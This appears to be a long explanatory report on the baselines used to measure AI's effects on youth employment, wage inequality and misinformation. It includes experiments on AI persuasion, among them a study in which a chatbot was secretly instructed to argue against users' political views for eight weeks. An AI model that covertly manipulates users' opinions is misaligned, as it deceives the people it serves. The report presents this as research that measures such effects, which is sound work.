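| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

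The agreement in the first row is reassuring because that row covers the industries where people use chatbots most and where the payroll sample has the most data. These industries employ 34 percent of the young workers in the payroll sample but only 22 percent of those in the survey.

This difference in industry mix explains little of the overall disagreement. Averaging the payroll gaps using the survey's industry shares gives about −11 points instead of −13. Most of the disagreement is within industries, especially education, health and public administration.

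The survey itself is part of the problem. The Census Bureau weights each respondent so that the sample matches the population, and it changed its method for 2024 to improve its estimates of immigration. The number of least exposed young workers in education, health and public administration fell by 12 percent using the published weights, but rose by 5 percent in a plain count of respondents. Using plain counts throughout would widen the survey's overall gap from 2.2 points to 4.7, which is still far below 13.2.

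The payroll records cover mostly larger firms, so young people who disappear from them may have found similar work at small ones. Job titles are also missing for about 30 percent of workers. The researchers fill in many of these from the worker's earlier or later records, and report that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent. If they drop the workers with missing titles instead, the fall is 8 percent. They say this choice does not drive their findings, and employment does fall either way, but the second estimate is a third smaller.

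Their regressions that adjust for shocks to individual firms are even more fragile. For the most exposed fifth of occupations, the August 2025 estimate was a fall of 11.7 log points, or about 11 percent. The same method applied to the improved data, which run to June 2026, gives a fall of about 5 percent, which is not statistically significant. For the next most exposed fifth, the estimated fall grew from about 10 percent to about 12 percent. If AI were the only cause, the fall should be largest in the most exposed occupations.

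A cautious reader would not quote 19 percent for the whole economy. There is strong evidence of a large gap, whatever its cause, for young people in finance, consulting and information, where two independent sources agree.

### Graduates against two other groups

Unlike payroll records, household surveys also show whether young people are out of work. In the survey Fairlie and Wu used, the unemployment rate among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 relative to the rate among either older graduates or young people without degrees.

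Each comparison can miss a harm. Older graduates do similar work, so if AI raised unemployment among all graduates, comparing young graduates with older ones would miss it. Young people without degrees are just as inexperienced, but if displaced graduates took jobs in shops and cafés, unemployment would rise in both groups and the difference would disappear. Using both comparisons makes a large harm harder to miss.

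The Economic Policy Institute reached a similar result with people aged 22 to 27. Young graduates were more exposed to AI than young non-graduates, scoring 1.00 against −0.61 on a combined index, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. The institute concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness. The similar increases are also evidence against disruption at universities being the main cause, since that too should have hurt graduates more. A general shortage of openings for beginners fits the figures better, though the spillover from graduates to non-graduates could produce the same pattern.

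Fairlie and Wu are unusually frank about how hard it is to choose a base year. Seasonal effects are easier to handle, because comparing one summer with another avoids them. Young graduates' unemployment is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6 percent in early 2026, so comparing spring with summer could show a jump of about a third that has nothing to do with AI.

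The choice of baseline summer matters because the pandemic distorted 2020 and 2021, and the job market for graduates was unusually strong just afterwards, which makes any later year look bad by comparison. Fairlie and Wu therefore compare 2026 with the four previous years. This avoids relying on one unusual summer, but those four years include both boom years and years that AI may already have affected.

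According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, the gap between the employment rate of recent graduates and the lower rate of all workers peaked at 12.1 percentage points in the summer of 2021. It shrank by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release and by another point in the year after. Measured from 2021, recent graduates lost 1.6 points of their advantage, more than a third of it too early for ChatGPT to have caused. Starting at the release leaves out that earlier decline and shows only the 1-point loss.

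Fairlie and Wu also looked at whether unemployment in 2026 was related to occupations' exposure to AI or to the availability of remote work. They found some evidence of higher unemployment where remote work was more available, which supports Lambert and Schindler.

### How wrong can parallel trends be?

Nearly all of these estimates assume parallel trends, and the history of exposed jobs suggests that the assumption is at least partly wrong. In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2023) proposed that researchers state how wrong the assumption could be and report every effect that remains possible. This is more careful than giving up on the estimate or subtracting the earlier drift as if it were sure to continue.

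One version assumes that, in each period after AI arrived, the two groups would have drifted apart without it by at most M times their largest drift in any earlier period. The researcher chooses M. Setting M to 0 assumes that parallel trends hold exactly, while setting it to 1 allows a drift in each period as large as the largest before AI.

The town from the first section lost 140 copywriting jobs relative to care work in the two years after AI arrived. In the two years before, copywriting had already lost 80 relative to care work. With M at 1, the drift without AI could have been anything from −80 to +80, so the effect of AI lies between

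−140 − 80 = −220 and −140 + 80 = −60

| M | Range for the effect of AI on copywriting jobs |
|---|---|
| 0 | −140 |
| 0.5 | −180 to −100 |
| 1 | −220 to −60 |
| 1.75 | −280 to 0 |

The last row gives the breakdown value, the smallest M at which the effect could be zero. Anyone who believes that AI did no harm to copywriting has to think that the other forces acting on it became at least 1.75 times as strong just as AI arrived, and the two sides can debate whether that is plausible.

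Another version assumes that the earlier drift would have continued, but allows its pace to change by a limited amount. If the loss of 80 jobs every two years could have sped up or slowed down by 30, the effect lies between −90 and −30. This version suits a steady decline, such as one caused by customers slowly moving to video. The yardstick version better suits occasional shocks in either direction. The full method also widens each range to allow for sampling error.

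A rough calculation applies the yardstick version to the Stanford result. From mid-2020 to November 2022, exposed jobs lost ground at an average of about 5.4 points a year. If drift continued at up to that rate in either direction (M = 1), it could total as much as 19 points over the 3.6 years to June 2026. The observed change was −18 points, so the effect of AI could be anything from −37 to +1. The breakdown value, the M at which the range first includes zero, is about 0.9. It falls to 0.6 or less if the yardstick is the jump at the start of the pandemic, when exposed jobs gained 13 points in no more than a year and a half.

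These values are low because of the pandemic, and few people think anything as disruptive to the pattern of work has happened since. Still, a sceptic can fairly say that the payroll data alone don't rule out an effect of zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could reasonably leave 2020 out of the baseline, but they would then also have to leave out the decline that followed, since it was largely a reversal of the same shock. That would leave only 2018 and 2019 to show how far exposed and less exposed jobs diverge in ordinary times.

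## Separating AI from earlier causes of wage inequality

Pay gaps in the United States widened for decades before AI chatbots came into use. College graduates earned 38 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989 (Krueger, 1991, *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*). Economists have attributed the widening to computers, industrial automation, trade, weaker unions and a falling minimum wage. To find out whether AI is now widening or narrowing these gaps, researchers need a baseline that includes any continuing effects of these older causes. The long dispute over the role of computers shows that such a baseline is hard to build.

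### Computer users and pencil users

Krueger used US household surveys from October 1984 and October 1989 to compare the wages of people who used a computer at work with the wages of people who did not. The non-users were his baseline for what users would have earned without computers. The wage premium he found for computer users in 1989 shrank as he made the two groups more alike.

| What users and non-users have in common | Extra pay for computer users |
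|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 38% |
| Education, experience and other personal characteristics | 21% |
| The same, plus broad occupation | 18% |
| The same, with occupation in more detail | 14% |
| The same, plus industry | 11% |

Krueger settled on a wage premium of 10 to 15 percent. He was unsure whether to adjust for occupation, because computer skills may get someone into a better-paid occupation. If so, adjusting for occupation leaves out part of the benefit of those skills.

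He then asked how much computers had widened the pay gap between more and less educated workers. Each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.6 percent higher pay in 1984 and 8.6 percent in 1989, a rise of 1.02 points before rounding. When he held computer use constant, the rise was only 0.64 points, so computers could account for

1 − 0.64 / 1.02 = 0.37

or 37 percent of the increase. Letting the computer premium vary with schooling, and keeping computer use at its 1984 level, raised this to about half. Both calculations leave out effects on people who did not use computers themselves, such as a boss whose secretary started using one.

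Employers may have given computers to workers who would have earned more anyway. Krueger checked for this in several ways. In 1989, secretaries who used computers earned about 9 percent more than those who didn't. Among young high school graduates, adjusting for test scores and grades barely changed the premium for using a computer. Krueger also reasoned that if the best workers had got computers first, the premium should have fallen as other workers got them. Instead, it rose slightly over five years, while the share of workers using computers rose from 25 to 37 percent.

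In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke applied the same method to tools that nobody thinks transformed the economy in the 1980s. In German surveys, people who used a pencil at work also earned a substantial wage premium, as did people who used a telephone or worked sitting down. Pencils surely didn't cause the difference; pencil users probably tended to have office jobs and skills that the surveys did not record, and the usual adjustments did not remove those advantages. The computer premium could still have been partly real, but a method that also produces a premium for pencils can't establish how much of it was.

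*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) used a later wave of the same German data and found that by 1998/99 the wage premium for using pencils had disappeared, while the premium for using computers remained. Computer users had also moved towards analytical and interactive work, which employers reward. This answers the pencil objection for the late 1990s, though employers could still have been giving computers to people who were already better at such work.

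Krueger's two surveys did not follow the same workers from 1984 to 1989, so he could not check whether computer users already earned more before they had computers. Humlum and Vestergaard did make this kind of check for Danish chatbot users.

### When the gaps grew

David Card and John DiNardo (2002) tested whether pay gaps grew as computers spread, as they should have if computers were the main cause. American wage inequality grew most in the early 1980s and was fairly stable in the 1990s, when computers were still spreading and improving quickly. In the figures Krueger cites, fewer than 10 percent of workplaces had personal computers in 1984, and over 35 percent had them in 1989. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, another study that re-examined Krueger's result, also found that the timing did not fit and that estimates of the computer premium were too high.

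The falling real value of the minimum wage fits the rise in wage inequality in the early 1980s better than computers do. The federal minimum stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation cut its value by more than a quarter. A study that attributes the whole rise in inequality since 1979 to computers implicitly assumes that, without them, wages at the bottom would have kept up with the rest.

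Timing is weaker evidence against the computer explanation when the top and bottom of the wage distribution are considered separately. David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney showed in 2008 that the gap between low and middle earners stopped growing after the 1980s, while the gap between middle and high earners kept growing. Computers could have contributed to the second gap even if the minimum wage explains much of the first.

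### Automation since 1980

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo revived the case for technology as a cause of wage inequality. They studied machines and software that take over workers' tasks, rather than tools that workers use. They attribute 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to falling relative wages among groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

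They divided the workforce into 500 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over. In simplified form, each industry adds

share of the group's pay earned there × the group's concentration in routine jobs there × fall in labour's share of the industry's income due to automation

Suppose automation cut labour's share of income in car manufacturing by 20 percent. A group that earned 30 percent of its pay there, and whose workers there were 1.5 times as likely to hold routine jobs as the industry's average worker, would have lost 9 percent of its tasks (0.3 × 1.5 × 0.2). A group that earned 10 percent of its pay there, and whose workers there were half as likely to hold routine jobs as the average, would have lost 1 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that wages grew more slowly in groups that had lost more tasks.

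The groups that lost few tasks are the baseline, so the comparison cannot detect a gain or loss that automation brought to everyone. To estimate the total effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo add a model in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks and lower costs increase demand. The model adds only automation and keeps the number of workers in each group fixed. But without automation, fewer young people might have gone to college, which would have made graduates scarcer and the college premium higher than in the model's baseline.

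The technology think tank ITIF (2021) objects that pay gaps between education groups began to widen in 1981, just as unions weakened, low-skill immigration increased and the minimum wage stagnated. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result holds when they control for the decline of unions, which partly answers the objection. But that control is hard to interpret, because weaker unions made it easier for firms to automate and the threat of automation also weakened unions. Union decline is therefore both a confounder and a channel for automation's effect on wages.

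ITIF also points out that automation was faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in earlier work that new kinds of work for people offset nearly all the displacement in those decades but much less of it after 1987. If so, the effect of automation depends on how much new work the economy creates, and a baseline from the 1950s is a poor guide to the 1980s. Acemoglu and Restrepo have no similar answer to ITIF's objection that averages for education groups miss the enormous gains of the top 5 percent. The 50 to 70 percent figure describes differences between groups, so it does not measure automation's share of all inequality.

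Others think technology is not to blame. EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* rejects the view that workers fell behind because they lacked the skills for new technology. In an EPI press release criticising coverage of Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier study of robots, Lawrence Mishel blames policy decisions about globalisation, collective bargaining, labour standards and unemployment. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, extend the argument to AI and blame excess employer power.

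Their argument suggests a different baseline, a world with AI in which workers have more bargaining power. This comparison may be more useful for policy, because a government can change labour law more easily than it can remove a technology. It doesn't show that the technology had no effect, because the same machine could reduce pay where workers have little bargaining power and raise it where they can demand a share of the savings.

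Another objection is that productivity grew slowly in the 1980s, which seems odd if technology was transforming the labour market. Krueger replied that if computers made the 35 percent of workers who used them 10 to 15 percent more productive, average productivity would rise by only 3.5 to 5.3 percent. A gain that small is easy to miss when spread over a decade, though it would matter a lot to the wage gap between users and non-users.

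### Who gains within a job

In several of the best-known experiments with generative AI, the weakest workers gained most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The baseline included agents who did not have the assistant yet. According to Alex Imas's summary in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, agents with the assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30 to 35 percent for less experienced agents and close to zero for the most skilled, whose work sometimes fell slightly in quality.

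Because the AI was introduced gradually, this study provides much stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose to use AI with people who did not. But it measures output, and the pay gap narrows only if pay follows output. The study also concerns an early assistant that suggested replies to a human agent. A system that handles the whole conversation might replace novices instead of helping them.

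A 2026 experiment by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, which Imas also describes, tested whether AI narrows performance gaps between people with different levels of education. In the experiment, 1,174 Argentine adults worked on a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about 75 percent smaller. When participants later worked without the assistant, most of the original gap returned.

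Open-ended work can produce the opposite result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15 percent, while weaker ones did 8 to 10 percent worse. A business owner has to judge which advice to follow, whereas a support agent can often use a suggested reply as is. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the overall evidence on inequality inconclusive. They note that novices' gains on simple tasks may come from pasting in AI output unchanged, which looks more like automation than learning.

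AI could narrow a wage gap by making some people worse off. If it lets many more people do expert work, the experts face more competition and their pay may fall. AI may instead raise pay in a job by taking over the easier parts, because the remaining work requires more expertise.

### How gaps can narrow and widen at once

Suppose a support company employs 100 novices, 100 experienced agents and 20 managers. Each novice resolves 2 issues an hour and each experienced agent resolves 3, for a total of 500. AI raises novices' output by a third, leaves experienced agents' output unchanged and makes managers more valuable. Customers still raise 500 issues an hour, so the company needs only 75 novices. Its revenue stays at $11 million a year, and the AI costs almost nothing.

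| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novice's pay | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| Experienced agent's pay | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Manager's pay | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Novices employed | 100 | 75 |
| Pay as a share of revenue | 80% | 77% |

Experienced agents now earn 21 percent more than novices, down from 33 percent, so inequality among agents has fallen. The gap between occupations has grown, since managers now earn 2.70 times as much as the average agent, up from 2.57. Owners keep a larger share of the revenue, and 25 people who would have worked at the company don't have jobs there.

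Those 25 people are missing from any survey of wages at the company. If they find no other work, pay can look more equal because the lowest-paid workers have dropped out of the data. Researchers studying inequality therefore have to decide whether their baseline covers everyone who would have had a job without AI or only those who still have one.

AI's effect on wage gaps also depends on who uses it. Imas cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. If AI makes its users more productive, this difference could widen wage gaps across the economy, even though novices gain most in experiments that give everyone access. Well-paid jobs are also generally more exposed to AI, which would widen gaps if AI mostly assists those workers and narrow them if it mostly replaces them.

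### Rising, flat or falling inequality

When chatbots arrived, American wage gaps were narrow by recent standards and still shrinking. The gap between high and low earners had widened since 1980, but in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that rapid wage growth at the bottom after 2020 had reversed about a third of that increase. The wage premium for college graduates also fell. They attribute much of the change to a tight labour market, in which low-paid workers could easily leave for better-paying employers. By 2025 the narrowing had stalled, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker showed pay growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter.

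The choice of trend can reverse the conclusion about AI's effect on wage inequality. Suppose high earners made 5.0 times as much as low earners when ChatGPT came out and make 4.9 times as much four years later.

| Assumed trend without AI | Ratio without AI | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, as in the 1980s | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| Flat | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Falling, as after 2020 | 4.6 | +0.3 |

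AI narrowed the gap under the first two baselines and widened it under the third. A falling trend is a reasonable baseline for the first few months after ChatGPT's release, but not for much longer. If a third of the post-1980 increase disappeared in about three years, continuing at that rate would eliminate all of it by 2029. Since the narrowing depended on a tight labour market, it should have slowed as hiring cooled, with or without AI. A baseline that falls at first and then levels off seems most plausible, although nobody can say exactly when it should level off.

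Comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones does not avoid this problem. Many of the least exposed workers, such as cooks and bartenders, are low-paid, so the tight labour market raised their wages particularly fast. In a study that starts in 2020, their gains could look like a loss that AI imposed on office workers. In a study that covers mainly 2024 and 2025, when the boost had faded, AI could appear to have raised office workers' relative pay.

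### Estimates so far

Chen, Kane and colleagues found that AI raised weekly earnings in more exposed occupations by $89. Those occupations tend to be well paid, so the result implies a wider gap between occupations. But the sharp rise in those earnings came in 2024 and 2025, just as wage growth for the lowest-paid workers was slowing. This timing and the change in how the survey recorded high earnings make $89 a doubtful measure of how much AI has widened pay gaps.

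In the Census study of college majors, early earnings fell by 13 percent among the graduates most exposed to AI. Such a loss narrows the pay gap between young graduates and young people without degrees, but widens the gap between young graduates and older ones. Anyone who reports only the college premium could therefore describe the loss as progress towards equality.

AI also seems unlikely to have had large effects on the overall wage structure so far, because many firms report little change. In a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, summarised by Imas, around 70 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, but over 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Executives may not notice small effects, and the survey does not show how pay changed for different workers. Still, these results are hard to reconcile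 with a change in wages as large as that of the 1980s.

Predictions about how AI will affect capital owners are clearer than predictions about wage gaps. Acemoglu (2025) predicts that AI will increase wage inequality less than earlier automation did, because its effects are spread more evenly across groups of workers. He finds no evidence that it will reduce wage inequality, and expects it to widen the gap between capital and labour income. By contrast, in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli of the International Monetary Fund find that AI could narrow wage gaps by displacing high earners, unless it makes those workers much more productive. But high earners also own more capital, so wealth inequality could rise even as wage inequality falls.

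Labour's share of American business income began falling long before generative AI. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, it was about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Much of the decline happened in the 2000s, so the record low by itself is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

The best direct estimates come from Europe and mostly concern older kinds of AI. Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini (2025) compared European regions using data since 2000. They found that a doubling of AI innovation in a region was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percent in labour's share of income. They estimate that AI may have lowered the average share, which is about 52 percent, by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. This effect is small, and innovation is an imperfect measure of adoption because a region can use AI invented elsewhere.

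Evidence from firms leaves it unclear whether AI widens or narrows wage inequality. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) studied over 12,000 European firms and, as Imas reports, estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent. To reduce selection bias, they used comparable American firms to help predict which European firms would adopt AI. They found no short-run job losses, and pay per employee was higher at firms that adopted AI. If pay rose by less than 4 percent, workers received a smaller share of a larger output. Pay gaps between firms may also have grown, since large firms usually pay more and 45 percent of them had adopted AI, compared with 24 percent of small firms.

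The executives in the Yotzov survey expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. If labour's share started at 60 percent and AI did not change pay per worker, it would become

60 × 0.993 / 1.008 = 59.1 percent

A 1.5 percent pay rise would cancel the fall in labour's share. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent. With the same output and unchanged pay, the share would then be 59.8 percent.

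## Measuring what AI adds to misinformation

Economists can look up what people earned before AI, but nobody keeps comparable records of the false stories people saw or believed. As a result, claims about what AI adds to misinformation often depend on an unstated baseline. That baseline might be no false content, the false content people already made, the same content made with older tools, or the same message delivered by a human.

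Suppose a campaign has a chatbot tell 1,000 voters a false story about a rival candidate, and 200 of them end up believing it.

| Baseline | Believers without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| No false content about the rival | 0 | 200 |
| The rumours people already spread | 120 | 80 |
| The same story with a hand-doctored photo | 160 | 40 |
| Volunteers telling the same story by text message | 180 | 20 |

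Only the last three rows measure what AI added beyond the rumours that already existed. The last row also assumes that the campaign could find volunteers for 1,000 conversations. If it had enough for only 100, they would convince about 6 people instead of 60, in addition to the original 120, and AI's contribution would be 74. Much of the dispute about AI and elections is over whether people would have used the older methods on the same scale.

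The excess-vocabulary method might detect traces of AI in political posts, but even an accurate measure of how much of the text AI wrote would not show whether people would have written the same falsehoods without AI.

### The case that fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so making it cheaper to produce has little effect. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet most internet users saw very few of them. A small group, mainly strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, consumed most of the total. Additional false stories would compete for the same people's attention.

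They also doubt that better fakes would matter much, because Photoshop already made convincing ones possible and AI can improve reliable news too. They argue that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for the added misinformation to outweigh the added reliable news. If someone reads 50 reliable stories for every false one, a 2 percent increase in the reliable stories they read adds one story, while the number of false stories would have to double to add one. But this arithmetic treats an extra reliable story as cancelling an extra false one, and an accurate report about road repairs doesn't correct a false one about a candidate's arrest.

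In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan applied the older-tools baseline to real cases. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. A voice impersonator, for example, could have recorded the fake call in which President Biden appeared to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

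Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count of misinformation about the 2024 American election in which crude fakes, such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. This limits how much AI could have added to the number of fakes. If there were 700 crude fakes and 100 AI ones, and nobody would have made any of the 100 without AI, AI raised the total by about 14 percent. If the people who made those 100 would have used older tools instead, AI would have added nothing to the total. The count doesn't measure how many people saw each fake.

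The cost estimate is less reassuring for larger operations. At $300 each, 39 fakes cost $11,700, which any serious campaign can afford, but 100,000 cost $30 million. The database would also miss any fake that nobody recognised.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the argument after the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. That is a fair criticism of the predictions, but a forecast can't serve as the baseline for measuring AI's effect, which could be much smaller than people feared without being zero. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments with comparison groups. Across 40 field experiments in American general elections, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Removing political adverts from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election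 had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or polarisation. However, these experiments tested conventional campaigning, not a chatbot that can answer a voter's objections at length.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another reason deceptive deepfakes have been scarce. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, in order to reduce legal and reputational risks. If this is the main reason, deceptive uses could increase wherever creators are anonymous or penalties are weak, even if demand for misinformation stays the same.

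### Scale, targeting and the 2026 midterms

The overblown-fears argument separates the cost of making misinformation from the cost of distributing it. This separation works for an article, which is cheap to write but still has to find readers, but less well for a conversation, where someone has to write a new reply each time the voter responds. *Misinformation reloaded?* mentions that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them falsehoods, but sets this aside as speculative. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2026 campaigns and covert influence operations had reportedly begun using AI to chat with voters by text. Campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, so they had a way to reach people but not enough staff to keep the conversations going.

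AI content was also a prominent part of the US midterm campaign. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported in April that most laws on deepfaked political content require political actors to disclose their use of AI but do not limit it. The word "inundated" describes the amount of AI content, not how much misinformation AI added. If a campaign that once hired an actor to mock its opponent now generates the opponent's face instead, the count of AI videos rises by one but the number of attacks stays the same. To estimate AI's contribution, researchers would need to count all deceptive content in 2026 and in earlier midterms, whatever tools people used to make it.

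Voters may also bring politics to a chatbot themselves. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations, included a request for a voting recommendation. At that rate, if Americans had a billion chatbot conversations before an election, about 100,000 would include such a request.

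The evidence on targeting is weaker. Chatbots can adapt their arguments to each person, which might make false claims more convincing, but Velez and colleagues say existing research finds only modest effects from tailoring political messages to individuals.

### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence on how AI compares with human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The table gives the results in points on that scale.

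| AI compared with | Their effect, relative to control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral chat | 0 | about 13 |
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row uses AI's results from a single study, so its figures add up to slightly more than 13. A campaign with no one to talk to voters could gain the full 13 points from AI, while one that already employs canvassers would gain about 6 by replacing them.

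AI's lead over the debaters came from its speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of who delivers the argument, because the humans and the AI wrote their own arguments. Isolating that effect would require an experiment that used identical words and changed only who seemed to have written them.

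These experiments tested persuasion about policies, but the results are relevant to misinformation because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very poor at recognising when their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whether AI leaves people better or worse informed depends on what it replaces. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Replacing a misleading leaflet with an accurate chatbot would reduce misinformation even if the chatbot got some facts wrong.

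In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers. The ratio between total donations would be smaller. If the control group gave 40 pence on average, for example, people who talked to AI would have given 61.3 pence, about 1.3 times the 46.6 pence given by people who talked to canvassers.

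Cost makes a larger difference. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. A campaign with a fixed budget could hold many more conversations by using AI, but comparing a single AI conversation with a single human one doesn't capture this.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

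### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In all of these experiments, participants had a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when such conversations have to arise naturally. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Two other groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of these two had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about an unrelated topic.

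Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect on that vote has a confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it could be zero.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely found an opening. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who heard it because they were in that group is therefore about

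0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations

This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the difference. The chatbot also wrote much less about basic income in covert conversations, typically 54 words compared with 212 in open ones.

A small effect could still change more votes if it reached more people. A company that shifted the votes of 50 million users by 1 percentage point would change 500,000 votes, while a campaign that held open conversations with a million people and shifted their votes by 21 points would change 210,000. But the 1-point estimate is uncertain, and it comes from people whom the researchers paid to have at least ten conversations a week, on a subject chosen because opinions about it should be easy to change. A determined company could argue more forcefully or train its model to be more persuasive, though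 it would risk detection. Even with the restrained instructions, people in the covert group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it.

The experiment also can't show how chatbots as a whole have affected political opinion, because the comparison group used one too. If the ordinary version had a political slant or made factual mistakes, both groups would have encountered them, and subtracting one group's results from the other's would have removed their effect.

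### Marginal risk

AI developers and regulators have to judge what a model might add before anyone can measure it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that they assess marginal risk, which is

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

The idea was developed for open models, which anyone can download and run. The baseline might be closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, or older technology such as web search.

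Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. For disinformation, an analyst would first specify who might misuse the model and how. She would then estimate how much disinformation there would be without open models, and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, she would look for evidence of what open models add and consider how easily defences could adapt. Finally, she would state her assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the one on disinformation. They add that these six studies are insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, though this doesn't make them wrong.

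A marginal analysis can find that AI adds to a harm. People used Photoshop to make fake sexual images long before generative AI, but Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models add considerable risk. Someone can adapt an open model to produce images of a particular person, and others can then use the adapted model without any expertise.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, but notes that most evaluations still don't make these comparisons systematically. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm an open model will do, because people can later modify the model and weaken its safeguards.

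### When the baseline includes earlier AI

Marginal risk can be misleading if the baseline includes AI models that are already available. Suppose 1,000 people would believe false stories without AI, and a regulator allows any model that raises the number of believers by no more than 15 percent.

| Model | Believers | Increase over previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,100 | 10% | 10% |
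| Second | 1,210 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 1,331 | 10% | 33% |
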